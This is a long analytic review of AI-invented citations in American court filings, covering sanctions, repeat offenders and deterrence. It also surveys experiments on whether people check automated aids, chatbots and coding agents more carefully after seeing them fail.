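Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates that there has been one documented AI error per 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. That supports Charlotin's view, reported by Robert, that there aren't that many AI-error cases, all things considered. But the figure doesn't show how often people who draft with AI file fakes, because the 41,000 include an enormous number of filings drafted without a chatbot, and the count of errors leaves out every fake that nobody caught.

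Liu and colleagues see the growing number of bad filings as a challenge to the prediction that well-publicised sanctions would make lawyers more careful. The growth does refute the expectation that the problem would go away by itself, but there might have been even more bad filings without the sanctions.

The same caution applies to the recent fall. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which would lower the share of drafts containing a fake even if nobody checked more carefully. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit as observing that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes. An opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't contain the quoted words.

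### Lawyers who appear more than once

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, comes closest to a count of repeat offenders. Pfefferkorn identified the lawyers in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. Five lawyers were implicated in more than one case. Four of them, including Christopher Kachouroff of *Coomer v. Lindell*, appeared in two cases each, and the fifth, a family lawyer named William Panichi, appeared in four within 30 days.

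Those five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases. If each of the other 102 had involved one lawyer, just under 5% of the 107 lawyers would be repeaters. The true share in the sample is probably a bit lower, because some cases involved several lawyers.

That 5% doesn't measure how often lawyers repeat the error after being caught. A lawyer who appears in two cases may have made the second bad filing before anyone flagged the first. Panichi's four cases came within 30 days, so some of those filings may well have predated the first complaint. The count also misses lawyers who repeated the error within one lawsuit, as Feldman did.

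The period was also very short. Vaquill later counted only 18 American lawyer cases in the database from 2023 and 2024 combined, so at least 96 of Pfefferkorn's 114 must date from 2025. Those lawyers had nine months at most to get caught again. Rajan's second bad motion came about a year after his first sanction, so a lawyer who repeated the error after a similar gap would usually look like a one-time offender in this sample.

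Still, five repeaters is far more than chance would produce. The United States has over a million lawyers, so if 114 cases had fallen on them at random, the expected number of repeaters would be practically zero. These lawyers must differ from the average in some way, perhaps in heavier use of AI, weaker checking or more suspicious opponents. But a lawyer with bad habits would be caught twice whether the first penalty had no effect or merely too small an effect, so the clustering is weak evidence about deterrence.

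Pfefferkorn also found that, of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small practices have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and often can't afford the main research databases. But they also make up much of the American bar, and we can't tell which kind of firm has the higher error rate without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each files. Large firms may also be better at finding an error and settling the matter quietly before a judge writes about it.

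### How to measure repetition

The cheap method would be to update Pfefferkorn's work by matching the lawyers' names across all 587 American entries. A careful person could do it in a few weeks, and it would be well worth having. A better study would go beyond the database:

1. List every lawyer whom an American court named in a decision about AI-invented material before a cut-off date. Identify them by bar number, since names are not unique, and record when someone first flagged the error to them.
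2. Collect what those lawyers signed over the next two years, in every court whose records are accessible.
3. Look up the citations in a random sample of those filings, without waiting for a judge to complain.
4. Do the same for similar lawyers whom no court has caught, and for the first group's filings from before they were caught.

Software could do part of the third step. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that check AI's work against real court records. The GPT-5 checker that Liu and colleagues tested found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but only about 41% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. A person would have to look up everything it flagged and some of what it passed.

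Simple name matching would bias the estimated repeat rate in both directions. The estimate would be too low because many repeats escape notice, lawyers sanctioned last month have hardly had time to offend again, and some lawyers leave the sample, such as Panichi, who was reportedly winding down his practice. Closer scrutiny after a sanction would push the estimate up by exposing repeats that would have gone unnoticed in anyone else's work. Name matching can also mistake two lawyers with the same name for one repeat offender, or count a lawyer who had already filed a second bad brief when the first was flagged.

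Lawyers who stop using AI are a problem for either method. They don't repeat the error, which is what the court wanted, but their clean records don't show whether they would check an AI system's work properly if they went back to using one. Ideally, the study would count errors per AI-assisted filing after the warning, which requires finding out who still uses AI. Asking lawyers confidentially may be the only practical way to do that.

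The comparison group in the fourth step matters because most careless lawyers will appear reformed whether or not a sanction changes their behavior. Suppose a lawyer files twenty AI-assisted briefs a year, one in fifty contains a fake, and courts catch one fake in ten. That lawyer can expect to be caught about once every 25 years, so even after a penalty that has no effect, the chance of getting through the following year without being caught is about 96%.

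### Doctors as a rough baseline

Medicine has longer records of professionals who faced consequences for their errors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) covers 66,426 malpractice claims that ended in a payment to the patient, made against 54,099 American doctors over ten years. Of the doctors with any paid claim, 84% had one and 16% had two or more. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims. The risk of another claim rose with each earlier one, and a doctor with three had a 24% chance of a fourth within two years.

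If lawyers resembled doctors, most of those caught once would never be caught again, and a small group would account for a disproportionate share of cases. But a paid claim is not a disciplinary finding, and it can follow a bad outcome that better habits wouldn't have prevented. Specialty also matters a great deal, since a surgeon faces more claims than a psychiatrist of equal skill. Lawyers can nearly always avoid a fake citation by looking it up, so repetition ought to be rarer among those who take the warning seriously. However, a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot every day may meet new fakes far more often than a doctor meets a situation that ends in a payment. The figure of 16 per cent over a decade is therefore not much use for predicting how many lawyers will repeat the error, though it does show that a follow-up needs to be long.

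### What a penalty can deter

*Specific deterrence* is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the person penalized. *General deterrence* is its effect on everyone else who hears of it. Rule 11 is meant to achieve both, and it limits a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition" or imitation. A judge must therefore predict, with almost no data, how people will respond to a given sum. Judge Wang made such a prediction in *Coomer v. Lindell* and later doubted that it had been correct.

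In his 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more reliably than the severity of the sentence. His evidence comes from policing and prisons, so it may not apply to careless professionals, but the figures on fake citations are consistent with his conclusion.

Vaquill found a median of $3,000 across the American lawyer entries that record a sum of money, including awards of the other side's legal fees. Suppose filing one brief without looking up its citations carries a 1 in 200 chance of costing that much. The expected cost is $15, far less than an hour of a lawyer's time. Multiplying the penalty by ten would raise the expected cost to $150, while keeping the original penalty and raising the chance to 1 in 10 would raise it to $300. These chances are invented, and the calculation leaves out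 embarrassment and lost clients, which must matter more than the money to many lawyers.

Being caught doesn't always lead to a penalty. Only 158 of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries record a sum above a dollar, and 116 record a professional sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations and wanted to impose a sanction.

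Low odds of detection can't explain every case of repetition, though. Feldman sent his false citation of *Mata* to a judge who was certain to check it. Rajan did check, but with the wrong tool, and a bigger fine wouldn't have helped him find a better one.

### Johnson v. Dunn

Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama made the best-known argument that small fines have failed. Three lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow, defending a case about the state's prisons, had put their names to filings with AI-invented citations. The firm already had AI policies and had warned its lawyers, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*.

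In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn* in the Northern District of Alabama, Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She decided against suspending them after seeing the results of an independent investigation that the firm had commissioned, and she did not sanction the firm or two other lawyers. She also required the three to send her order to people involved in their other pending cases. Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions* quotes the ethics expert Jayne Reardon, who singled out that requirement because lawyers care so much about their reputations.

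Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite", as 1819 News quotes her. This is an argument about general deterrence, and we lack the denominator needed to test it. EDRM put the American total at the time at 144 or more, which is consistent with fines having had no effect or having prevented several hundred other cases. Her reasoning would also count against her own remedy, disqualification. American entries involving lawyers kept rising after her order, but that alone doesn't show that disqualification doesn't work. Six days after the order, Cassie Preston of Gordon Rees filed her motion with invented cases in another federal court in Alabama. Preston may never have heard of *Johnson v. Dunn*, and a penalty can't deter people who don't know about it.

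Manasco also argued that a fine fails to reflect how serious it is to fabricate citations, or the harm it does. A judge can reasonably think a severe penalty is deserved without knowing whether it will deter anyone. Manasco was also using the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, so Rule 11's limit did not bind her in the same way.

### The discount for owning up

Courts also respond to how lawyers behave once someone finds the error. In *After the Hallucination* (2026), the legal analyst Adam Feldman, who is not the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, reviewed 100 recent, resolved American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Such consequences were substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new inaccuracies after being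 told of the error, and markedly less common when lawyers admitted the error promptly.

Some judges have said that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had been "more forthcoming". In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that lesser sanctions might have been warranted if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their brief.

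Adam Feldman's comparison can't establish how much of the difference is due to candour, because lawyers with one bad citation and an innocent explanation find it easier to confess than lawyers with twenty, and judges would have treated them more gently anyway. The review also measures how judges respond to lawyers, not how the lawyers check their next brief. Leniency for a prompt admission should make it easier for lawyers to accept that there was an error, which is the first of the five links. Harsher penalties could make this harder, because a lawyer who expects to lose a licence has more to gain from insisting that the error was a formatting mistake.

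## Does seeing an automated aid fail make people check it more?

People usually check an automated aid more after seeing it fail, for at least an hour or two. But they mostly add checks on the part that failed, and some open the right information without taking it in.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on automation much simpler than a chatbot, such as alarms and fault-finding programs. The researchers decided when the aid would fail and could watch how people checked it while it was working, whereas a judge sees only the briefs that someone complained about. But the experiments were somewhat less realistic, because most participants were students at a simulator who had no clients or licences to lose.

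### Failures that nobody notices

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

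The constant group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor, so frequent failures apparently don't guarantee careful monitoring. One likely reason is that people can't learn from failures they don't notice. If both the routine and the person miss a malfunction, nothing seems wrong to the person, who then has, if anything, slightly more reason to relax.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people kept making the same mistake. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers told these students that the monitor was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right.

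The students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while students without a monitor missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although an accurate map and gauges were on the same screen. Nine of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed followed all six, and only one followed none.

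The students received feedback during practice but apparently not during the main trials, so nobody had flagged these errors to them. The results do show how often people can repeat a mistake when nobody points it out. On average, the students guessed that the monitor's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still acted on most of its wrong instructions. So a lawyer who complains that chatbots are unreliable may not be checking them any better than one who admires them.

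### How the Berlin researchers measured checking

A group of psychologists in Berlin ran the most direct tests of whether failures change how people check an automated aid. They had engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself until something broke, and then an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they always had to divide their attention.

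The simulator hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or refute a diagnosis. A student who clicked on one could see it for ten seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis required, so they could calculate a checking score:

checking score = necessary readings opened before ordering a repair ÷ readings necessary to confirm the diagnosis.

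If the aid diagnoses a leaking valve and confirming this takes four readings, a student who opens three of them before ordering the repair scores 75%. This score is more informative than a count of missed failures, which also depends on luck and on whether the student reads the dials correctly. It also measures checking on the many occasions when the aid is right.

That score can't measure how well people monitor for faults that the aid fails to announce, because the aid gives no diagnosis for them to confirm. To measure this monitoring, the researchers counted how many readings the students opened per minute while the aid reported that all was well.

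### People check the part that failed

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this simulator to compare warning people that an aid can fail with both warning them and letting them experience failures. They trained 24 students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring the instructions. All were warned that the aid could fail and told to cross-check it. Half also experienced failures in training, when the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each twenty-minute unit how well they had done, so any fault they had overlooked was a flagged error.

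In the test that followed, the students faced 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Students who were only warned | Students who also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
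| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The percentages for the first unannounced fault match 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. The groups were tiny, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

By the second unannounced fault, about twenty minutes after the first, the warned students had caught up. Most of those who had missed the first fault must have noticed the second, so experiencing one failure got them to notice a fault when the warning had not. This result is encouraging, and it is the closest these experiments come to measuring whether people repeat a mistake. The students apparently didn't need to be told about their first mistake, presumably because they saw the cabin readings drift far out of range.

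But missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong one at the end. Students who had caught two missed alarms in training, and usually two more in the test, still accepted a false explanation of the next fault.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite arrangement, with the aid giving false diagnoses in training. Students who saw these errors went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur. But they didn't open more readings while the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, the students learned about the function that had failed and treated the other one as before.

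This narrow effect also seems to last. In a later experiment, 45 people returned a week after training to supervise a similar simulated process. Those who had trained with missed alarms were still very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues regard this narrow learning as partly a good thing. A flat battery in a smoke detector is no reason to doubt the thermostat, and an overseer who distrusted everything after one fault would waste a lot of time. They also note that Muir and Moray (1996) had found the reverse, with distrust spreading from one function of a system to another. Continuing to trust one function after another has failed is harder to justify when a single language model has produced the case name, the quotation and the summary of the ruling. A lawyer caught citing a nonexistent case has good reason to check the quotations too, but the experiments suggest that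 many people wouldn't think to do so.

### First and second wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that students who had received wrong diagnoses in training were less complacent about checking the aid. Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger test of whether such experience helps when the aid later fails in the same way. They randomly assigned 88 students to four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and two did not. In each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses and the other saw twenty before the aid gave a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

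| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis if it was their first, and under 5% if it was their second. This is the best evidence from these experiments that seeing an aid fail protects people against the next failure of the same kind. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports on the same 88 students, so it is not independent confirmation.

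The result rests on eleven people. If one more of the experienced students had followed the bad advice, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result also compares students who had met a failure, whether or not they had fallen for it, with students who hadn't met one. Some of the experienced students must have caught the first wrong diagnosis, so they are more like a lawyer who spots a fake case before filing than one whom a judge catches afterwards. In their small sample, Bahner and colleagues compared students who missed the first unannounced fault with students who caught it, and found that the two groups checked the aid about equally well.

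The feedback was also unusually good. When a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and the spacecraft kept malfunctioning. The student could hardly deny the error or blame it on a mix-up between drafts, and had a strong reason to find the correct diagnosis at once. Joshua Douglass, who called his invented cases formatting errors, had no comparable signal. The students got through the first two of the five links almost automatically, so their success is mostly evidence about the later ones.

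The Berlin percentages are a poor guide to other kinds of work, because the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis varied from about 20% to about 75% between experiments with nearly the same simulator. More practice may explain some of the variation, since the 88 students had an extra training day. The differences between randomly assigned groups within one experiment are more reliable than any of the rates.

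### Looking without seeing

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, with 56 students, some followed an aid's wrong advice even after opening the right readings. Fourteen of the students diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 had one of three aids: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried out those actions once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

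Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The type of aid made no significant difference.

Only seven of the eighteen had skipped necessary readings. The other eleven had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, and so had perfect checking scores.

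According to the log files, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as people do when they notice an inconsistency. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. They seem to have kept clicking through the readings after they had stopped thinking about them.

To test this, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

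- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they showed. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much too low.
- One had opened them all, remembered them correctly and followed the diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

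Poor recall doesn't prove inattention, because a student who noticed the low flow, explained it away and accepted the diagnosis might later remember a normal flow that fitted the decision. But the reading times in the first experiment were recorded before the decision, and they also suggest inattention. So people probably can look at a contradiction without noticing it, though four students are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

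This is a problem for any organisation that tries to fix an oversight failure by requiring more steps, because the students' clicks would have satisfied an auditor despite their inattention. Something similar may have happened in *Coomer v. Lindell*, where the lawyers had a citation report but still cited nonexistent cases in a filing. It is unclear whether experiencing a wrong diagnosis stops this inattention. Only two of the students who had already seen one followed the second, too few to show what went wrong.

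### How long the extra checking lasts

Several earlier studies had found that a single failure can sharply reduce people's trust in an aid. Manzey and colleagues tracked how trust changed after a failure in the two groups that worked for about two hours. They asked the students at intervals to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, and hid the question among others to make its purpose less obvious.

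Students who saw no early failure trusted the aid more as correct diagnoses accumulated, but their trust dropped steeply when it went wrong. When the aid failed at the start, students' trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for that failure, and these students never trusted the aid as much as the other group had. The second failure lowered their trust again, but by less than the first.

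Students who had experienced the early failure regained their trust in the aid but kept checking it just as thoroughly. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing over the two hours.

The students kept checking even as their trust in the aid returned, which counts against the worry that people will stop checking as soon as an aid has behaved well for a while. It also suggests that distrust was not their only reason for checking. They may have formed a habit, or the early failure may have convinced them that the aid could always give a wrong diagnosis, however good it seemed.

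But the students worked for only two hours, and checking took little effort. Most diagnoses took two to four clicks to confirm, and skipping the checks would only have given the students more time to record carbon dioxide levels. A lawyer who looks up every case in every draft spends unbilled hours on it for months. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects develop over months or years in real workplaces, and that their experiment had to compress them into an afternoon.

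The first experiment suggests that people check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. Over time, the students stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, which was an efficient way to save effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the most complex faults, which they could confirm only by also adjusting the system and watching the result, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The shortfall was largest among students whose aid did the most for them, and the steps they skipped were mostly adjustments.

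Only two of the experienced students followed a second wrong diagnosis, both after twenty correct ones rather than five. That could be the start of a decline, or it could easily be chance. Among students with no early failure, those who saw the longer run of correct diagnoses made fewer errors, the opposite of what we would expect if they had become complacent.

### What practice and training can do

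*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This seems more pessimistic than the results above justify. Yet Manzey was also an author of the Berlin experiments, in which some kinds of training clearly helped.

Instructions alone did poorly, as the review suggests they would. The Berlin researchers warned every student that the aid could fail, but most of those who got only the warning missed the first unannounced fault. Practice with a working aid also teaches people little about its failures, because they rarely see one.

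Skitka's second study is harder to reconcile with the review. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they *could* check the automated monitor against the gauges and map, and another that they *must*. The third group also had to check, but was first told that people tend to rely too much on such monitors, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both.

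The students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who had learned about the errors themselves followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. So it seems to help people to know what they are likely to get wrong, not only that they must check.

Although the training covered both kinds of error, the improvement was again narrow. None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version of the study. Omission errors may be harder to fix by explanation because nothing prompts the person to act. People can check an instruction just before they obey it, but to catch a silent failure they have to keep checking all the time. The Berlin students did keep checking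 after they encountered missed alarms, so people can learn to do this from experience.

The 2010 conclusion is sensibly read as saying that training doesn't eliminate these errors, which is correct. Students trained to recognise commission errors still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six, and 18% of the Berlin students with experience of missed alarms missed another. But training does reduce the errors, so the conclusion is wrong if it means otherwise.

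### People who give up on the aid

Some people react to an error by abandoning the aid, even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion* and demonstrated it in five studies. In some of them, people used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do, and could rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, often themselves.

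Everyone chose whether a model's or a human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Some had first compared the model's forecasts with the actual results and seen that it made mistakes. They were less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't seen it perform, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

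A person who gives up an aid after its first mistake will not repeat an error it caused, but may make more errors overall. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the 18 faults correctly while it worked, compared with about 91% for students without one. Even counting the wrong diagnosis that many of them followed, the aided students were right about 98% of the time. Skitka's students also did better with the monitor, responding correctly to about 89 out of 100 events instead of 84.

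### Why some people abandon an aid and others keep following it

People's responses depended partly on what they were able to do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's forecasters had no way to check a prediction before the result came in, so they could only use it or reject it. The Berlin students could check a diagnosis with a few clicks, and the aid was part of the job. Lower trust might lead the same person to switch off a forecasting model but check a diagnosis more carefully. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Most overseers of AI systems can edit the output, so they may be less inclined to abandon the system than the original studies suggest.

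But people who can stop relying on an aid don't always do so. The students in Skitka's study were free to ignore the monitor and thought it less reliable than it was, but on average they followed about four of its six wrong instructions.

The visibility of the error probably matters too. The forecasters saw each prediction next to the true result, so they could not overlook the model's mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish *misuse*, relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, neglecting it, and they name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. People can easily miss an alarm's failure to sound, but a false alarm interrupts them, and they then see that it was wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lose trust in aids especially when the aids fail at tasks the users find easy. People could therefore stop using an aid that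 makes only obvious mistakes but keep trusting one whose subtle mistakes do more damage.

Workload is the best-supported explanation for why people go on missing failures. In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Detection was worse when people also had to steer and manage fuel. Someone supervising an aid usually has other work to do, whereas a forecaster choosing between a model and a person can give the choice full attention.

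Finally, people differ in how prone they are to complacency. A review of complacency research by MITRE (2021) describes a questionnaire meant to measure this, with items such as whether cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers. Such a measure would be useful because some students in Skitka's results followed every wrong instruction and one followed none. An experiment can find that people check better on average after a failure even if a few of them don't change, and those few could account for many of the repeated errors.

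## Does this hold for chatbots and AI agents?

This holds to some extent for chatbots and AI agents. The evidence is thinner than for older automation, but it also suggests that people check better after learning that they let a mistake through, and that many still let the next one through. In the closest test, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers supervised a coding agent. About half of those who missed a hidden defect and then saw their results missed the next hidden defect too.

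Most other recent experiments put errors into a language model's answers and counted how often people followed them. These experiments show that people rely on bad advice, but not whether the same people would do so again after learning it was wrong.

### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They ran no experiment of their own. Their main contribution is to separate three things that researchers often run together:

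- *scepticism*, recognising that an answer may be wrong
- *verification*, checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error
- *reliance*, letting the answer affect a decision

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable. The passenger might doubt this but buy the ticket anyway, or look up the refund policy and misread it. An experimenter who recorded only the purchase would count either case as reliance on the chatbot and could not tell what went wrong.

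The review classifies all 18 experiments in its table as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Judging by the table's descriptions, none was designed to show people an error they had let through and then measure how they checked the next answer.

The review also found little evidence that general warnings work. Medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, perhaps because they give people something specific to check.

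*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking directly, including clicks on links and web searches. When the interface gave no indication of the model's uncertainty, people showed no statistically significant tendency to check wrong answers more than right ones, so they had apparently not noticed which answers needed checking.

### Programmers who saw their own results

Dissanayake and colleagues recruited people with at least basic Python skills and analysed data from 36 of them. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and one with a visible defect that they caught. A comment beside the failed checks explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee correct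 code.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions, so anyone who had let the silent defect through was shown the error. The share who fixed the silent defect rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second.

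The published counts are also enough to work out how people who let the first silent defect through did on the second. Sixteen participants fixed exactly one of their two silent defects, which means that six fixed both. Twenty-five people therefore let the first through and have a recorded result for the second. Twelve of them fixed the second and 13 did not. Of the ten who had fixed the first, four let the second through.

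Thirteen out of 25 is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how often people repeat AI-caused errors. Twelve of the 25 fixed the second defect, which is a real improvement on the seven or so expected from the first-round rate if nobody had learned anything. But no comparison group did the second round without seeing its first-round results, and some of the gain may come from practice with the tasks. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. People in a study may also suspect a trick, and one participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

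The participants improved by checking better rather than more often. In both rounds, about 92% went beyond the required checks. In the first round, 15 people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but four of them didn't realise what it meant. In the second round, 20 produced such evidence and only one of them failed to recognise the defect. Some of the Berlin students in the spacecraft experiments had a similar problem, opening the right readings without taking them in. In this study, the problem became rarer after participants saw their results.

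The programmers' confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Across both rounds, those who had failed to fix the defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 about 79% of the time. Asking them how sure they were would have given a manager almost no help in deciding which code to recheck.

Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

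### How long one visible failure helps

Caution may fade quickly. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between.

If so, a single good output undid most of the benefit. But the eleven cases come from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

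A visible failure might also reasonably lead a programmer to trust the next pass more, because it shows that the automatic checks catch the agent's mistakes. The results between rounds showed programmers that code they had approved was wrong even though it had passed the checks. This difference could explain why people did better in the second round although visible failures had no overall effect.

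Professionals also seem to trust work that passes checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research that found experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent would follow its plan.

### Whether people keep using a model that fails

Some experiments show people a model's errors and then measure whether they still rely on it, but not how they check it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people relied heavily on a language model's advice from the first trial (83% of the time in one experiment), before they had seen many good answers. Without feedback, people changed their minds in response to the models 89% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer and 44% when they had been confident.

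Feedback about the model's failures reduced reliance. But reliance fell to around chance, 21%, only among people who had been very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. This is discouraging for oversight, because people often turn to a chatbot when they don't know the answer. Cassie Preston, for example, was working in an area of law that was new to her.

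In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams from another person's instructions. Participants were randomly assigned to see it fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them.

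| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 |

People responded to errors, but weakly. The tool's visible success rate fell from 90% to 50%, a drop of more than two-fifths, while bids fell by less than a quarter. The bids also reflect people's doubts about their own ability to write instructions and their dislike of gambling, so they don't measure trust alone.

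Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25). This differs from the earlier finding that people especially lose trust in aids that fail at tasks users find easy. People also showed little sign of algorithm aversion, since those who had watched the tool fail half the time still bid for it.

The participants were not responsible for the errors and had nothing to check. The experiment therefore tests whether people use a tool less after seeing it fail, which is only part of the assumption behind oversight.

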